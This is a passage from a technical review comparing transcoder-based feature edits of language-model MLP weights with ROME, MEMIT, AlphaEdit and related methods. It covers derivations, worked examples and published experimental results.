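Even a small error at one layer can affect all the layers after it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the real model and in a version built from transcoders, with the original error terms added back and attention held fixed. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. Larger transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises partly because the transcoder version does not recompute the normalisation after a change.

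A weight edit runs in the real model, so it avoids these approximations. But if a researcher chose the feature for its predicted effect ten layers later, even a perfect translation may produce a different effect. The edit's own error also passes through the later layers, which may amplify it, reduce it or change its direction, and a test at only the edited layer would not detect these changes.

Edits to separate features in several layers interfere with each other the same way the updates for one cross-layer feature do. It is safer to edit the earliest layer first and refit each later update on the partly edited model.

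Edits to W_out in the same layer add up, and so do their leaks. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits with equally large intended effects, each with a typical leak of 1% of its intended effect. If the edits add perpendicular vectors, the combined leak is about 10% of one full edit. If they all add the same vector and leak with the same sign on the same tokens, the combined leak equals one full edit. Fitting all 100 features together does not reduce the leak, because the readout vectors stay the same.

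Added neurons avoid this build-up when their gates are exact, but surrogate errors still accumulate. If 20 features each account for 80% of a real effect of 10 units, all along the same direction, removing them leaves 40 units on a token where all 20 fire. Removing features that never matched a real mechanism may also subtract something that other parts of the layer depend on. Either problem could contribute to the greater loss of general knowledge that models tend to show when PISCES edits more features. After many edits, the layer also differs from the one the transcoder was trained on, so the transcoder becomes a less reliable guide to further edits.

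## How a feature edit differs from ROME's closed-form edit

A ROME edit starts from a sentence that the model should complete differently, whereas a feature edit starts from one unit of a transcoder. Both make a rank-one change to W_out and use the matrix C to limit damage elsewhere. They differ in what triggers the change and what it adds.

### How ROME builds an edit

To make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", ROME first finds a key k*, a hidden vector that represents the subject. Meng and colleagues put 50 random texts, each two to ten tokens long, in front of the subject's name. They record h at the name's last token in the chosen layer and average the 50 vectors.

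The second step is to find v*, the value that the layer should output for that key. Gradient descent finds it while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step, a trial vector replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and the loss falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

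The third step is to find the weight change that makes the layer return v* for k* and disturbs ordinary text as little as possible. That means minimising

E‖ΔW h‖² subject to ΔW k* = v* − W_out k*

With a vector m of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output coordinate, setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW C = m k*ᵀ, so ΔW = m (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by k* and using the constraint gives m, and the result is

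ΔW = (v* − W_out k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that W_out already stores its existing keys and values with the least possible squared error. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption.

### What the constraint guarantees and what C protects

The constraint guarantees that the edited layer returns exactly v* when its hidden vector is exactly k*. No real prompt is likely to produce that vector, because k* is an average. But ΔW is linear, so its average effect over the 50 sampled texts is exactly the intended change, with some texts receiving more and others less. On any hidden vector h, the update adds this multiple of v* − W_out k*:

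k*ᵀC⁻¹h / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C protects ordinary text on average. The mean squared change over that text is

E‖ΔW h‖² = ‖v* − W_out k*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The denominator is the last section's measure of unusualness, which averages 6,400 over individual tokens in GPT-2 XL. For a key with that average value, the typical change on other text is therefore 1/80 of the intended change.

The average change can be small even when the changes on rare text are large. Text about other Paris landmarks makes up a tiny share of Wikipedia, so it has little influence on C. The hidden vectors for those landmarks may still be close to k*, so tests of specificity use neighbouring subjects.

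The guarantee also covers only one way of retrieving the fact. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because the subject, and therefore the key, differs.

### The same update at two scales

The least-squares feature update derived earlier is δ (C⁻¹E[h z_i])ᵀ. To compare it with ROME, suppose the feature fires on a share p of tokens, always with hidden vector k* and activation 1, and give both methods the same change δ. Then E[h z_i] = p k*, and the readout vectors are

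Least squares: r = p C⁻¹k*

ROME: r = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The least-squares vector points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter: it equals ROME's vector multiplied by p k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is 1 − U. ROME makes the full change on the key however much this affects other inputs, while least squares makes a weaker edit that leaks less.

In the two-neuron example, let k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* is (1, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 2, so ROME's readout vector is (1/2, 1/2). The two updates add these multiples of δ:

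| Input | Wanted | ROME | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total squared error | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The two edits differ more when the key is rare. When (1, 1) makes up 1% of inputs, least squares adds about 4% of δ there and 2% on the other inputs. ROME still adds all of δ on the key and half of it on the other 99%. Neither edit is useful, because least squares changes the output on the key too little and ROME changes the other outputs too much.

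*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* makes a closely related comparison, between ROME and MEMIT. It treats ROME as the exactly constrained version of a problem that MEMIT solves by least squares. When both insert one fact into one layer, their scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are almost identical. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT's edits carried over to fewer paraphrases (91.7% against 96.7%) but preserved slightly more neighbouring facts (82.8% against 80.8%), which is the trade-off the algebra predicts.

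The relationship also holds for a feature that fires on many different hidden vectors. If ROME's formula uses the key

k = E[h z_i] / E[z_i²]

and the change δ, the result is exactly the least-squares feature update divided by 1 − U. A feature edit is therefore a weakened ROME edit whose key is an average over every context where the feature fires, instead of over 50 texts about one subject.

### One fact or a whole concept

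A transformer processes text from left to right, so its representation of "Tower" cannot depend on "is in the city of", which comes later. ROME's key therefore identifies the subject but not the relation, and the edit acts whether the text goes on to discuss the tower's location, height or designer. Only the choice of v* can keep those other facts intact. *ALOE* (2026) addresses this by computing each key from the whole request, including the relation. It trains the keys against prompts with the same subject but a different relation, which are harder to distinguish from the request than random prompts are.

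Editing a "French cities" feature is a poor way to change the single fact of where the Eiffel Tower is. The feature may not fire on "Eiffel Tower" at all. If it does, rewriting its decoder direction to favour Rome also changes what the model writes about the Louvre and Lyon. If one in 10,000 of the feature's firings concerns the Eiffel Tower, the edit makes unwanted changes at the other 9,999, and even a perfect translation into the original weights reproduces all of them.

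*SCAN* reports that the prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of", which both call for "Dutch", activated the same two transcoder features in layers 19 and 24. The first feature's decoder direction favours words such as "Spanish" and "Arabic", and the second's favours words such as "Korean" and "Russian". The features evidently represent languages in general, so using them to change the model's answer about Stieltjes would risk changing its answer about Lijphart too.

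Features that fire on the subject's last token are more specific. *SCAN* measured the overlap between the features selected for different prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, using features from all positions, a prompt overlapped slightly less with its own paraphrase (0.26) than with a prompt about a different subject (0.30). Using only features active at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 with the paraphrase and 0.16 with the prompt about a different subject. A group of these features could therefore identify a subject fairly well, although any one of them might still be too broad.

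ROME is just as poorly suited to changing a concept. Imagine a layer with three neurons. The first fires on every French city, the second only on Lyon and the third only on Marseille:

```
Text                  h            ROME edit for Lyon    Feature edit
Lyon                  (1, 1, 0)            1                  1
Marseille             (1, 0, 1)            0                  1
Other French cities   (1, 0, 0)            0                  1
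```

If C comes from text that includes all of these cities, ROME's readout vector for Lyon is (0, 1, 0). It gives no weight to the neuron that all French cities share, because using that neuron would also affect the other cities. This is ideal for changing a fact about Lyon, but removing the whole concept of a French city would take a separate edit for each city and would miss any city not on the list. A feature whose activation equals that of the first neuron has the readout vector (1, 0, 0), so a single edit covers all French cities.

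The two methods also obtain the added vector differently. ROME searches for v* by running the rest of the model, so the search can compensate for what later layers do to the vector. But v* has no label, and nothing shows which of its components produce the answer. A decoder direction comes with an interpretation that the researcher can check against text, but it may have little influence on the intended answer. ROME also avoids surrogate error because it doesn't use a transcoder, whereas a feature edit takes its trigger, and usually its direction, from one.

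*SUIT* (2025) brings ROME-style edits somewhat closer to feature edits. It assumes that a key mixes components specific to one entity with components many entities share, and builds the edit from the specific part only. It also restricts the added vector to directions that strongly affect the answer.

### A feature's trigger with an optimised value

A researcher can combine the two approaches by taking the trigger from a transcoder feature and finding the added vector δ by gradient descent. Suppose the researcher wants the model to give distances in miles wherever a feature for road distances fires. There may be no existing decoder direction that produces this behaviour, so the researcher can compute r = C⁻¹E[h z_i] as usual, then search for a δ that makes the model write "miles" on a set of example texts. As in ROME, a second loss term should penalise changes in the model's predictions on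 other text.

During the search, adding (r · h) δ at every token is better than adding z_i(x) δ, because (r · h) δ is what the edited weights will add and the search can therefore account for leaks. But the search can also lengthen δ to mask a poor trigger, which enlarges every leak.

Two published methods come close to this combination, but neither changes the MLP's own weights. One of them, *SCAN*, applies its optimised decoder changes only when the features selected for the current prompt overlap enough with those stored for the edit.

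*Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Xue, Bolik and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TCPE to correct a model's mistakes in translating Java code into the language D. TCPE replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and applies ROME's formula to the transcoder's decoder matrix. The key is now a vector of feature activations averaged over random prefixes, and gradient descent finds the value. TCPE then keeps only the columns of the update that belong to features whose activation exceeds a threshold.

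If the threshold is zero, the constraint still holds after the other columns are dropped, because their entries in the key are zero. But ROME's full update uses those columns to cancel unwanted changes on other text, so the shortened update disturbs that text more than the full one does. Refitting the update with only the active features, as in the earlier edits of a few neurons, would give the least disturbance possible with those features. The edited transcoder also stays in the model, along with its reconstruction error.

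Conversely, an edit can pair ROME's key with a known decoder direction. The model would then produce a feature's output for one subject, while the feature itself would still fire on the same inputs.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extends ROME to thousands of facts. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the wanted changes in output as the columns of R. MEMIT minimises

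λ E‖ΔW h‖² + ‖ΔW K − R‖²

and the solution is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The constant λ is the "covariance adjustment factor" mentioned earlier.

A feature edit can be written in this form. Its keys are the hidden vectors on all tokens where the feature fires, and its wanted changes are the corresponding multiples z_i(x) δ. The tokens where the feature does not fire are the ordinary text to leave unchanged. A feature edit is thus like a MEMIT batch in which every "fact" adds the same vector at a different strength, so it has rank one, while a MEMIT update can have rank as high as the number of facts. Giving more weight to the tokens where the feature fires has the same effect as lowering λ.

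EMMET, the batch version of ROME from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix it inverts for the new facts. That makes the calculation stable, but the edit is no longer exact.

MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller weight changes tend to do less damage. It first finds the change that the residual stream needs after layer 8, then divides that change among the six layers by the procedure described earlier for cross-layer edits. Spreading is optional, however. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* found that MEMIT could insert 4,096 facts at once into a single layer of GPT-J, though only 256 into one layer of Llama 2 7B.

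Spreading the edit across layers is less suitable for a feature of a per-layer transcoder, because T(x) specifies a change to the output of one MLP layer. Earlier layers could add part of that vector to the residual stream, but each would have to read out the feature separately, and the model may not have computed it yet. Their edits would also change x, the input to the feature's own layer, and therefore which tokens the feature fires on.

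### AlphaEdit and the null space

ROME and MEMIT keep disturbance to existing knowledge small, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent it altogether. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and looks for directions in which those keys have no component. An update that responds only to such directions leaves the edited matrix's output unchanged for every stored key.

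To find these directions, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero. If the columns of Û are the eigenvectors they keep, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects any vector onto the allowed directions. With R and K as before, and K_p holding the keys of earlier edits, the update is

ΔW = R KᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

P doesn't depend on the new facts, so it has to be computed only once.

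The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. Each edit therefore slightly changes outputs it should preserve, and these changes accumulate. In *BetaEdit*'s measurements on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit often changed these outputs more than MEMIT did. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main editing scores and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000.

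The projection is easy to apply to a feature update. If P comes from the eigenvectors of C, the best readout vector within the allowed directions is simply P r. The cost is also easy to calculate. Let u_j be the eigenvectors of C and σ_j their eigenvalues. Without a ridge term, the share of the squared target that the update explains is

1 − U = Σ_j (u_j · E[h z_i])² / (σ_j E[z_i²])

After projection, only the terms for the remaining directions count.

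Removing a direction from the edit to protect ordinary text can remove the entire edit. In the two-neuron example, C has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and 1/3 along (1, −1). The feature that fires on (1, 1) has r = (1/3, 1/3), which lies wholly along (1, 1), so removing that direction leaves no update.

Projection is especially likely to weaken edits to common features. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* explains that projection weakens a factual edit when its key overlaps with directions that existing keys fill densely. A common feature's own tokens help fill those directions. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens and its average hidden vector on them has length 1, those tokens alone make the mean square of h along that vector at least 0.1, ten times a cutoff of 0.01 on the eigenvalues of C. With a true null space, any sample that included the feature's own tokens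 would completely protect them from the edit.

Leaving those tokens out of the protected sample helps, but a small cutoff doesn't guarantee a small leak. If τ is the cutoff, the mean squared leak on the protected text can be as large as τ‖r‖². Suppose the part of the average firing vector that lies in the allowed directions has length only 0.1. Then r needs a length of at least 10 to deliver the full change on that vector. With τ = 0.01 and ‖r‖ = 10, the bound is 1, which allows a typical leak as large as the edit itself.

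The null-space step seems more useful for protecting a short list of contexts. A researcher could collect 500 hidden vectors from text closely related to the feature and require r · h = 0 on each. In GPT-2 small, that leaves at least 2,572 of 3,072 dimensions for the edit. If the columns of a matrix B span those dimensions, the best readout is

r = B (BᵀCB)⁻¹ Bᵀ E[h z_i]

In the two-neuron example, protecting (1, 0) gives r = (0, 1/2), which adds 0, 1/2 and 1/2 on the three inputs. Protecting (0, 1) as well leaves no edit. The protection is exact only for the listed vectors, so the researcher should also test the edit on similar text outside the list.

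### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. They ran the model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that it usually no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations at one token and layer, or a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect on average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. ROME's edits also generalised best when made in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that facts are stored there.

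Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a larger tracing effect at a layer predicts a more successful ROME edit there, across 652 individual facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

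Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so causal tracing had little variation to explain among the other layers. But they also found a weak relationship between tracing results and edit success when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tests editing tasks closer to causal tracing, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in edit success, beyond what the choice of layer explained. The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

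Their explanation is that information builds up across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Later work mostly agrees that tracing is a poor way to choose a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts Hase and colleagues' result and instead uses the gradients for the old and new answers to choose layers. Raunak and Menezes tried their edit at each encoder layer of their translation model and found it worked at only a few.

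The relationship between tracing effects and edit success may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, the correlation between the two across layers was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing showed little effect.

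*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem is the method of localisation, not localisation itself. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact about the subject from later ones that extract the answer. It finds that causal tracing selects a larger share of the extraction components, where edits are less robust. Editing the lookup components should then be more reliable. If so, knowing the mechanism does help, as long as the method identifies the right part of it.

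Choosing a transcoder feature also determines which layer is edited. A feature's activity shows that its layer carries some information, but not that a change there will have the largest or most lasting effect. Location may matter more for removing a computation than for overriding it. The erasure experiments don't settle this, because they only lowered the probability of the right answer, and an override at another layer can do that while leaving the stored fact in place. The direct test is to find candidate features in several layers, add each one's target change T(x) while the model runs, and compare the effects on varied prompts before translating any of them into weights.

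## Experiments that set feature-based edits against ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

No published study appears to have written a transcoder feature into a language model's original weights and compared the result with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. In related work, researchers have edited a transcoder and left it in the model, edited the original weights without a transcoder, and used transcoders to examine weight changes made by other methods.

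*Through the Looking Glass* is one of the closest comparisons, because it tests a single-unit edit to the original weights against a ROME-style update. In its main example, the edit moved a token from 578th to first in the model's ranking and raised the loss on other text by 0.25%. But the model was only the size of GPT-2 small, and the unit's trigger came from the model's own weights, not from a transcoder feature.

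Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, compares a feature-based weight edit with ROME directly, but in image classifiers. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the vector that enters the classifier's final layer. Let w_kj be the weight that connects coordinate j of that vector to class k, and c_j the chosen feature's decoder entry for that coordinate. Suppressing the feature replaces w_kj with

w_kj · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

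where α sets the strength. Suppressing a "church" feature cut the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. A version of ROME adapted to the classifier did about as well, so the test cannot rank the two methods. The formula also shrinks every weight on a coordinate that the feature uses, including the parts that serve other features. It therefore has no equivalent of the readout vector r, which is the hard part of translating a transcoder feature.

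### ROME inside a transcoder

TCPE, the method that runs ROME inside a transcoder, offers a closer comparison. Xue and colleagues tested it on 600 Java functions, which CodeLlama 7B had to translate into the language D. Each translation had to pass ten unit tests. They grouped the failures by compiler message, chose four common kinds of error and edited a correction for each into the model. For TCPE, they first replaced the MLP in layer 19 with a transcoder, and they tried three widths:

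| Method | Hidden units in the edited layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Targeted errors fixed | Correct translations broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 11,008 (original MLP) | 57.5% | 57.3% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| TCPE | 11,008 | 57.8% | 63.0% | 30.6% | 6.1% |
| TCPE | 16,384 | 58.3% | 64.0% | 32.9% | 6.9% |
| TCPE | 32,768 | 58.2% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 5.7% |

MEMIT did much worse, with a final accuracy of 47.2%. The unedited model reached 61.3% when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

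The gain reported in the paper's abstract, from 57.5% to 64.0%, compares the original CodeLlama with an edited version that also contains a transcoder. Of the 39 additional functions that the edited version translates correctly, 5 came from swapping in the transcoder and 34 from the edit.

ROME fixed almost as many of the targeted errors as TCPE, with 42 functions fixed compared with 46 for the 16,384-unit transcoder. However, ROME broke 56 translations that had been correct, while TCPE broke 24. TCPE's advantage on this task is therefore almost entirely in specificity.

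Xue and colleagues attribute this to the transcoder's features, which they say respond to single concepts, where MLP neurons respond to several. In a blind rating, they judged 33 of 50 random features from the 16,384-unit transcoder interpretable, compared with 4 of 50 neurons. But the narrowest transcoder has only as many units as the MLP it replaced, and its edit gained 31 functions, nearly as many as the wider ones (34 and 35), so a larger dictionary of features evidently isn't necessary. Sparse activation may be enough, but the ratings cover only one width, so it is unknown whether the narrow transcoder's features are equally clear.

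TCPE also makes two changes to ROME at once, using a transcoder and restricting the update to active features. Separating their effects would require running the full ROME update in the transcoder and a similarly restricted ROME update in the original MLP. The closest method in the comparison is FiNE, which edits selected neurons of the original MLPs. It raised accuracy by only one point and broke 13.6% of correct translations, which suggests that restriction alone does not explain TCPE's result. However, FiNE edits several layers and chooses its neurons differently.

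The size of the gain also depends on TCPE's activation threshold. For the two wider transcoders, the table gives the result for the best of eight thresholds. With 16,384 units, the other seven thresholds led to final accuracies between 61.5% and 62.5%, all higher than ROME's. Their gains were 19 to 25 functions, compared with 34 for the best threshold.

Another experiment in the paper reverses the selection and updates only the features that are silent on the edit prompts. This changed 16,237 of the 16,384 columns but raised accuracy by only one function. Xue and colleagues conclude that silent features carry little of the knowledge. However, the update could not have changed the output on the edit prompt itself, because a silent feature's column adds nothing to the output, whatever values it contains.

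The same experiment is more informative about other text, where some of those features fire and the full ROME update would use their columns to cancel side effects. Changing these columns alone broke only 0.6% of the correct translations, so there were probably few side effects to cancel on this benchmark.

On the standard factual benchmarks, the gain in specificity had a cost. These tests used Llama 2 7B, with a transcoder four times as wide as the residual stream:

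| Benchmark | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ROME | 99.5 | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| | PMET | 99.1 | 51.8 | 58.7 |
| | TCPE | 99.5 | 49.1 | 62.5 |
| zsRE | ROME | 97.7 | 56.5 | 49.7 |
| | PMET | 96.9 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| | TCPE | 97.8 | 50.1 | 70.9 |

TCPE changed fewer neighbouring facts than ROME, but its edits carried over to fewer paraphrases. Any edit with a narrower trigger would show this pattern, even if its features were meaningless. PMET, a relative of MEMIT that uses no transcoder, achieved most of the same gain in specificity. The transcoder may still help, but one score per method can't show whether TCPE offers a better trade-off than a weaker or narrower ROME edit.

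The central difficulty of translating feature edits into the original weights remains untested. On the Java task, TCPE needed to change at most 69 columns for all four corrections because few features were active. The same prompt activates far more neurons in the original MLP, and a readout vector has to reconstruct the features' activations from all of them.

### Feature edits behind a gate

*SCAN*, which optimises transcoder decoder directions and adds the resulting change while the model runs, reports much larger advantages. Its main test makes 1,000 edits in sequence and scores the model at the end. These are the CounterFact results ("reliability" is another name for efficacy):

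| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 55.4 | 18.4 | 32.6 |
| | GRACE | 100 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| | *SCAN* | 100 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | AlphaEdit | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| | *SCAN* | 100 | 98.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| | *SCAN* | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT build their edits into the weights, so all 1,000 are in force on every prompt. *SCAN* stores its edits separately, along with the set of features each one changed, and selects which edits to apply to each prompt. It finds the features that matter most for the prompt and calculates their overlap with each edit's set, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. An edit applies only if this overlap exceeds 0.25. For instance, two sets of 60 features that share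 24 have an overlap of 24/96, which is exactly at the threshold.

This gate seems to account for most of the result. On the first 1,000 CounterFact cases, *SCAN* separately measured how often the threshold classified prompts correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, it accepted 93.8% of paraphrases and rejected 92.1% of prompts about other subjects. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 99.2% and 93.1%. The rejection rates are within about 0.2 points of the final locality scores, as expected, because a closed gate leaves the model unchanged. Questions unrelated to the edits rarely open the gate, which also explains why scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU held up after 3,000 edits, when MEMIT's had collapsed.

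A gate does not guarantee good results. GRACE also has one, which compares hidden vectors by distance, and it almost never applied an edit to a paraphrase. Transcoder features are evidently much better than GRACE's distance rule at recognising that two prompts concern the same subject. This is a real advantage in deciding when an edit should apply, but it is little evidence that changing sparse decoder directions does less damage than changing dense weights.

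A fair comparison would either apply the same gate to stored AlphaEdit updates or keep *SCAN*'s decoder changes on for every prompt, but the published results include neither test. The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage because AlphaEdit and MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8 in all three models, which have 26, 36 and 32 layers, while *SCAN* could change features in every layer.

A weight edit can't reproduce this gate. The overlap depends on which features matter across the whole model, and *SCAN* has to trace their influence on the answer to calculate it. A rank-one update of W_out is gated only by r · h, which depends on one layer at one token. *SCAN*'s scores therefore don't show how well the same decoder changes would work as weight edits.

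### Reading weight edits through a transcoder

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) worked in the opposite direction, editing facts into the original weights with MEMIT and then using a transcoder to see what changed. They edited layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, with one fact per copy of the model, and examined each copy through a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. The transcoder came from the unedited model and stayed fixed. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph before and after the edit to show which active features contribute to the answer and by how much.

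After the edit, the transcoder described the model less accurately, but only on prompts about the edited fact. Friedman and Song tracked the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the answer that passes through features instead of the transcoder's error terms. Across 20 edits, it fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompts and their paraphrases, but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring subjects. Completeness, a more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06 on the edited prompts. These results suggest that the error terms took over part of the computation that the features could no longer describe.

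The median replacement score on edited prompts worsened from 0.47 with one fact edited into the model to 0.36 with ten, then stayed near 0.35 up to a thousand.

Retraining the transcoder on the edited model did not help. Friedman and Song trained it further on general Wikipedia text until it imitated the edited model as well as it had imitated the original. With a single edit, it met that standard at the first check, after about 181,000 tokens, because changing one fact has almost no effect on how the model processes general text. The score on the edited prompts barely recovered. With 50 or more edits, the training ran longer but altered the transcoder so much that its activations no longer resembled the old ones, even on the unedited model. Training on text about the edited fact might work better, but it risks changing what the features mean.

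They also counted how many features changed across 500 edits. Features that had been inactive before the edit made up 94.4% of the edited model's graph, and 27.2% of the features in the original graph disappeared. For both figures to hold, the edited model's graph must contain on the order of ten times as many active features as the original. A transcoder running on unfamiliar inputs could activate that many extra features, so most of them probably have little to do with the edited fact.

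Friedman and Song filtered the features by measuring how much activations changed on neighbouring prompts, where the answer should stay the same. They kept only features whose change was larger than 99% of those changes. The remaining features that increased made up 14.0% of the edited graph, and those that decreased made up 3.2% of the original graph.

They then tested whether the selected features cause the answer. In the unedited model, they took the top 5% of the features that the edit changed, set them all to new values at once, and measured the effect on the score (logit) of the new or old answer. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. These are the results over 24 edits:

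| Aim | Filter | Features that the edit changed most | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | Off | +10.0 | +5.9 |
| | On | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Lower the old answer | Off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| | On | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the model before and after an edit helped find features that produce the new answer. It was no better than the simpler ranking at finding features that support the old answer, and it was worse with the filter on. Each figure comes from the strength that worked best for that set, so all the figures are optimistic. In feature edits, people usually remove a feature to weaken something the model already does, and an ordinary attribution graph seems to be enough for that.

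When an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the top changed features included some related to the fact, such as ones for French museums and Roman history. But other changed features had nothing to do with the edited fact. One feature in layer 7 was among the top features for 12 of the 25 edits compared, whatever the subject. It was active at the subject's last token and is within the range of layers that MEMIT changes, so it probably responds to the edit itself.

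Another experiment supports the idea that fact edits share a common component. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single mask that switches off a subset of the edited weights. The mask reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones. Applying it during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers. Part of a successful ROME edit's effect may therefore come from a generic disturbance that draws attention to the subject. A feature edit without this disturbance could score lower even if it is the more faithful change.

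These results are a reason not to check a weight edit with the transcoder used to choose it. At the edited layer, the transcoder's activations can't show whether the edit worked. Changing W_out does not change the layer's input x, so the activation z_i(x) stays the same even after a perfect removal. In later layers, the edit changes the transcoder's inputs, and Friedman and Song found that the transcoder is least reliable on prompts where this happens.

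It is safer to run the transcoder only on the unedited model, where its features still have their original meaning. The researcher computes T(x) there, compares it with ΔW h, and then checks the edited model's final predictions to see whether the change had the intended effect. Nobody has measured whether feature edits disturb later transcoders less than MEMIT does, but they may, because decoder directions are vectors that the model already writes, while MEMIT's gradient descent can find unusual ones.

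### Sparse features for a real weight change

Transcoder adapters avoid the problem of an outdated transcoder by modelling the weight change itself. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length. In each layer they kept the original MLP and trained a small transcoder T so that

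MLP_original(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

They trained all the layers together, to match the fine-tuned model's predictions and internal activations. Everything outside the MLPs came from the fine-tuned model.

With the original MLPs and no adapter, this hybrid chose a different next token from the fine-tuned model 28.5% of the time. An adapter with an average of 0.1 active features per token in each layer cut that to 13.6%, and one with 10 active features cut it to 9.2%. Training the MLPs directly on the same data gave 8.5%. Ordinary transcoders, which have to reproduce the whole layer, typically need 20 to 200 active features.

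Most of this fine-tuning's effect on the MLPs looks sparse, in that each token needs only a few features. This does not imply that few weights changed or that a low-rank update could reproduce the change, because each layer's adapter has 8,192 features (about 229,000 in the whole model), and different tokens use different features, each with its own threshold. The result makes it more plausible that a useful edit can consist of a few features at a time, but it does not make translating those features into weights any easier.

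Hu and colleagues also removed 5,623 features that seemed to make the model hesitate. Some promoted words such as "wait", and others fired on the formatting at the start of the conversation. Without them, the adapter version produced "wait" 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 5.5, and its answers were less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. As a control, they removed random features, and even 50,000 of those had a smaller effect.

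The edit worked less well on the real fine-tuned model. The researchers added the same features with negative output, which is how a run-time edit would remove them. The model became incoherent at full strength, and at half strength its answers grew shorter and slightly less accurate. They suspect that the features received unfamiliar inputs. Translation error can't be the cause, because separate code supplied the change exactly. An edit to thousands of features in 28 layers can evidently fail at full strength even before anyone writes it into the weights.

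An adapter trained on a model before and after a ROME edit could also show how specific the edit is. The edit would be specific if a few features that fire on the subject described the whole change. If the adapter needed many features on unrelated text, those features would show where the edit has unintended effects.

### The missing comparison

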